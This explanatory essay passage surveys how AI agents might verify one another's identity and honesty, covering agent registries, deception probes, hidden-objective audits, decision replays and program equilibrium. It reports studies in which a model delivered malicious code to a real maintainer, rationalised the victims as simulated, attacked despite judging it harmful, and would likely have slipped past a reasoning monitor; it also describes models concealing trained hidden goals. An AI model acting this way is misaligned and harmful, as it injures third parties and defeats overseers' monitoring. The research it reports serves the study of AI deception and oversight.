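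Other projects try to establish who an agent is and leave judging its reputation to others. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source software projects, took in the Agent Name Service on 10 November with the support of 11 organisations. The service ties an agent to an internet domain with the kind of certificates that websites use. In an example from Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, the agent's name also includes a version number, which can alert a buyer to an update. The specifications are still drafts. Even when an agent's identity is verified, according to the site, "Applications still decide what a peer may do." A dishonest seller can register a domain as easily as an honest one, and can register another after losing the first.

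Tying an agent to its owner makes a change of name more difficult. GLEIF, which oversees a global system of company identifiers, plans to link each agent to a verified organisation and show what the agent may do and for how long (McConvey, 2026, *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent*). In the United States, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft project for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The project would look for ways to trace an agent's actions to its own identity and then to the person who gave it permission to act (Biometric Update, *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*). The draft drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). Even if such a system works and the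 laptop buyer knows whom to sue, it still won't know what the seller's agent intends.

### How well do models judge one another?

Language models can catch many lies by reading what another model wrote, but the text doesn't reveal every lie. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tested lie detectors on about 73,000 lies and honest answers from four models with published weights. The detectors systematically missed certain kinds of lie, especially those that can't be identified from the transcript alone. A seller's lies about its own motives are usually of this kind.

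Agents can also misjudge others in a way that suits them. During the AISI test, Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as invented characters in the exercise. To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues asked several models whether the maintainer was real (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). All sometimes gave invalid reasons for thinking otherwise, Mythos 5 most often. For example, it took a file written for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such assistants too.

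Järviniemi and colleagues found clearly invalid reasons only in favour of the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 also made these errors more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, probably aimed at finishing the task. It resembles the self-deception that Trivers described and can mislead observers in the same way, because a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may also accept the excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, for this reason, Anthropic's own monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in a similar incident at the company.

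Models may also favour text written by language models. In *AI–AI Bias*, Laurito and colleagues (2025) had models including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B choose between items such as products, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models chose the item with the machine-written description more often than human judges did. A human seller could therefore lose business to an AI seller with identical goods, regardless of how honest either seller is. All the models tested are now old.

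A shared personality does not seem to attract agents in the same way. In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 choose a partner for various tasks from six candidates, each with a two-sentence personality profile describing one strength and one weakness. The instructions stated that all six had the same model, tools, speed and cost. The table shows the choices in 150 trials in which the choosing agent had no assigned personality.

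| Candidate | Chosen | Where it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 68.7% | Planning and problem solving (96.7% of trials in each) |
| Open to new ideas | 22.0% | Creative work (100%) |
| Neurotic | 9.3% | Analytical reasoning (36.7%) |
| Extraverted, agreeable or balanced | 0% | None |

In another 225 trials, the choosing agent also had one of the five marked personalities. It picked a candidate with its own personality 11.1% of the time, below the 16.7% expected by chance. Conscientious agents chose their own type in only 28.9% of trials and often hired a worrier or an inventive partner instead, apparently because they were looking for traits they lacked.

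The agreeable candidate was not chosen in any of the 375 trials. Wang and colleagues consider this a mistake, because agreeable people tend to improve human teams. But the profile also described the candidate as reluctant to disagree even when that would be useful, which is a good reason not to hire it as a critic or adviser.

The experiment doesn't show whether models prefer honest partners, because none of the profiles mentioned honesty, or whether they prefer partners built on their own model, because every agent ran on the same one. But with two sentences of self-description, a candidate went from never being chosen for a creative task to always being chosen, even though the choosing agent had been told that the candidates were equally able. An agent could easily write the same two sentences without having the traits they describe. Agents that chose partners on observed conduct might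 be harder to fool.

### Looking inside a model

Human gossips can only infer what someone thinks, but the developer of a language model can examine its internal workings. As a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the activations during honest answers from those during deceptive ones.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a probe for deception on Llama 3.3 70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They set it to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations, and it caught between 95% and 99% of deceptive answers in their tests. They still judged it too weak to be a robust defence. As with language-model judges, false alarms are a problem when lies are rare. If a seller lied in only 1% of its answers, about half of the flagged answers would be honest.

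Inspection can also reveal a hidden goal. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known biases in the systems that score models' answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found it, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, didn't.

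A buyer is usually in the position of the fourth team. The seller controls the model and has no reason to let a stranger inspect it. A seller that did could show the buyer an honest model and use another for sales. ERC-8004 allows for technical proofs, including certificates from secure hardware, that a particular program produced a particular result, but these are part of the registry that was not yet operating. Even with perfect proof of which model was running, the buyer would still have to find out what that model wants.

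The reasoning a model writes before acting is easier to inspect than its activations, but it is often incomplete. In AISI's replays of the incident, models had considered the possible harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the cases where they went ahead with the attack, depending on the model. A monitor that flagged only reasoning about harm would have missed the other cases. Penalising a model for bad motives in its reasoning can also teach it to hide them.

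### Replaying a decision

Researchers can return an AI agent to the moment before a decision, change one fact, such as the audience, the stakes or the chance of exposure, and see whether it acts differently. This is impossible with a human seller, and it comes close to the ideal test for real honesty because everything else stays the same. Repeating the envelope game in this way could show whether an agent cooperates only when the temptation it sees is small.

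Järviniemi and colleagues replayed Mythos 5's attack. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, so the researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. The agent then continued in a simulation, where none of its actions could reach the internet. Separately, the researchers asked it whether the attack would harm a real person.

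With about four of the 16 edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would do harm and was outside its task. With all 16, it still attacked every time. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm someone. A buyer therefore learns little by asking a seller's agent how it would behave.

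Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios with similar temptations. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
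| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The bottom two rows show a difference that a record of acts can miss. Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 ever tried to deliver an attack, so their records on this measure are equally clean. But Opus 5.5 never prepared an attack, while GPT-5.5 sometimes did and stopped mainly because of obstacles, so GPT-5.5 might well go further where the obstacles were smaller.

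The newer Anthropic models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Mythos 5 said in only 2% of its runs that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much the newer models have improved and how much they have become better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model in the table, attacked in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it may have thought that nobody could get hurt.

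Replays that remove the audience test an agent's honesty only if the agent believes the audience has gone, which is a serious limit. They also require access to the model, its instructions and its history, which a trading partner seldom has. An independent auditor could run the replays and publish the results, but these would describe the agent only as it was on the day of the test.

### Programs that read each other's code

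If agents could read each other's decision rules, they could cooperate without reputations. Moshe Tennenholtz showed this in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player in a prisoner's dilemma submits a computer program, and each program can read the other's code before choosing a move. If both players submit the same program, one that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, they each earn 1 under Friedman and Resnick's payoffs. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects, and the player who switched earns at most 0.

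This is an equilibrium even if the players meet only once and nobody else hears what they did. In the condition for lying, g > δpL, only later losses deter a liar. Here the penalty comes in the same round, because the other program reads the plan to cheat before moving.

Two copies of Tennenholtz's program that would otherwise cooperate will defect against each other if one has an extra space in its code. Barasz and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the comparison of texts with logical proof. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if different people wrote them differently, and FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

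Proofs of this kind can be very hard to find. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) offers a simpler method, in which a program simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's move. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each cooperates without simulating anything with a small probability, say 5%. The chain of simulations then ends after about 20 steps on average, and both programs cooperate. An opponent that always defects exploits the program only 5% of the time and gets an average payoff of 0.10, compared with 1 for cooperating.

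Language models can write and read programs like these. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had models do this in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerged. A model that can read another agent's code may still miss a trick in it.

Nobody can prove much about how a language-model agent will behave, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and simulating it requires a copy of the model and its prompt. Agents can still hand particular decisions to short programs that others can check, much as Tewolde and colleagues' agents delegated moves to a mediator with a published plan. A laptop seller could publish a program that holds the buyer's money and refunds it if the battery fails a test on arrival. The buyer's agent could then read the code instead of judging the seller's motives about the battery. It would still have to rely on the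 seller's word about how the previous owner treated the laptop, because the program has no test for that.
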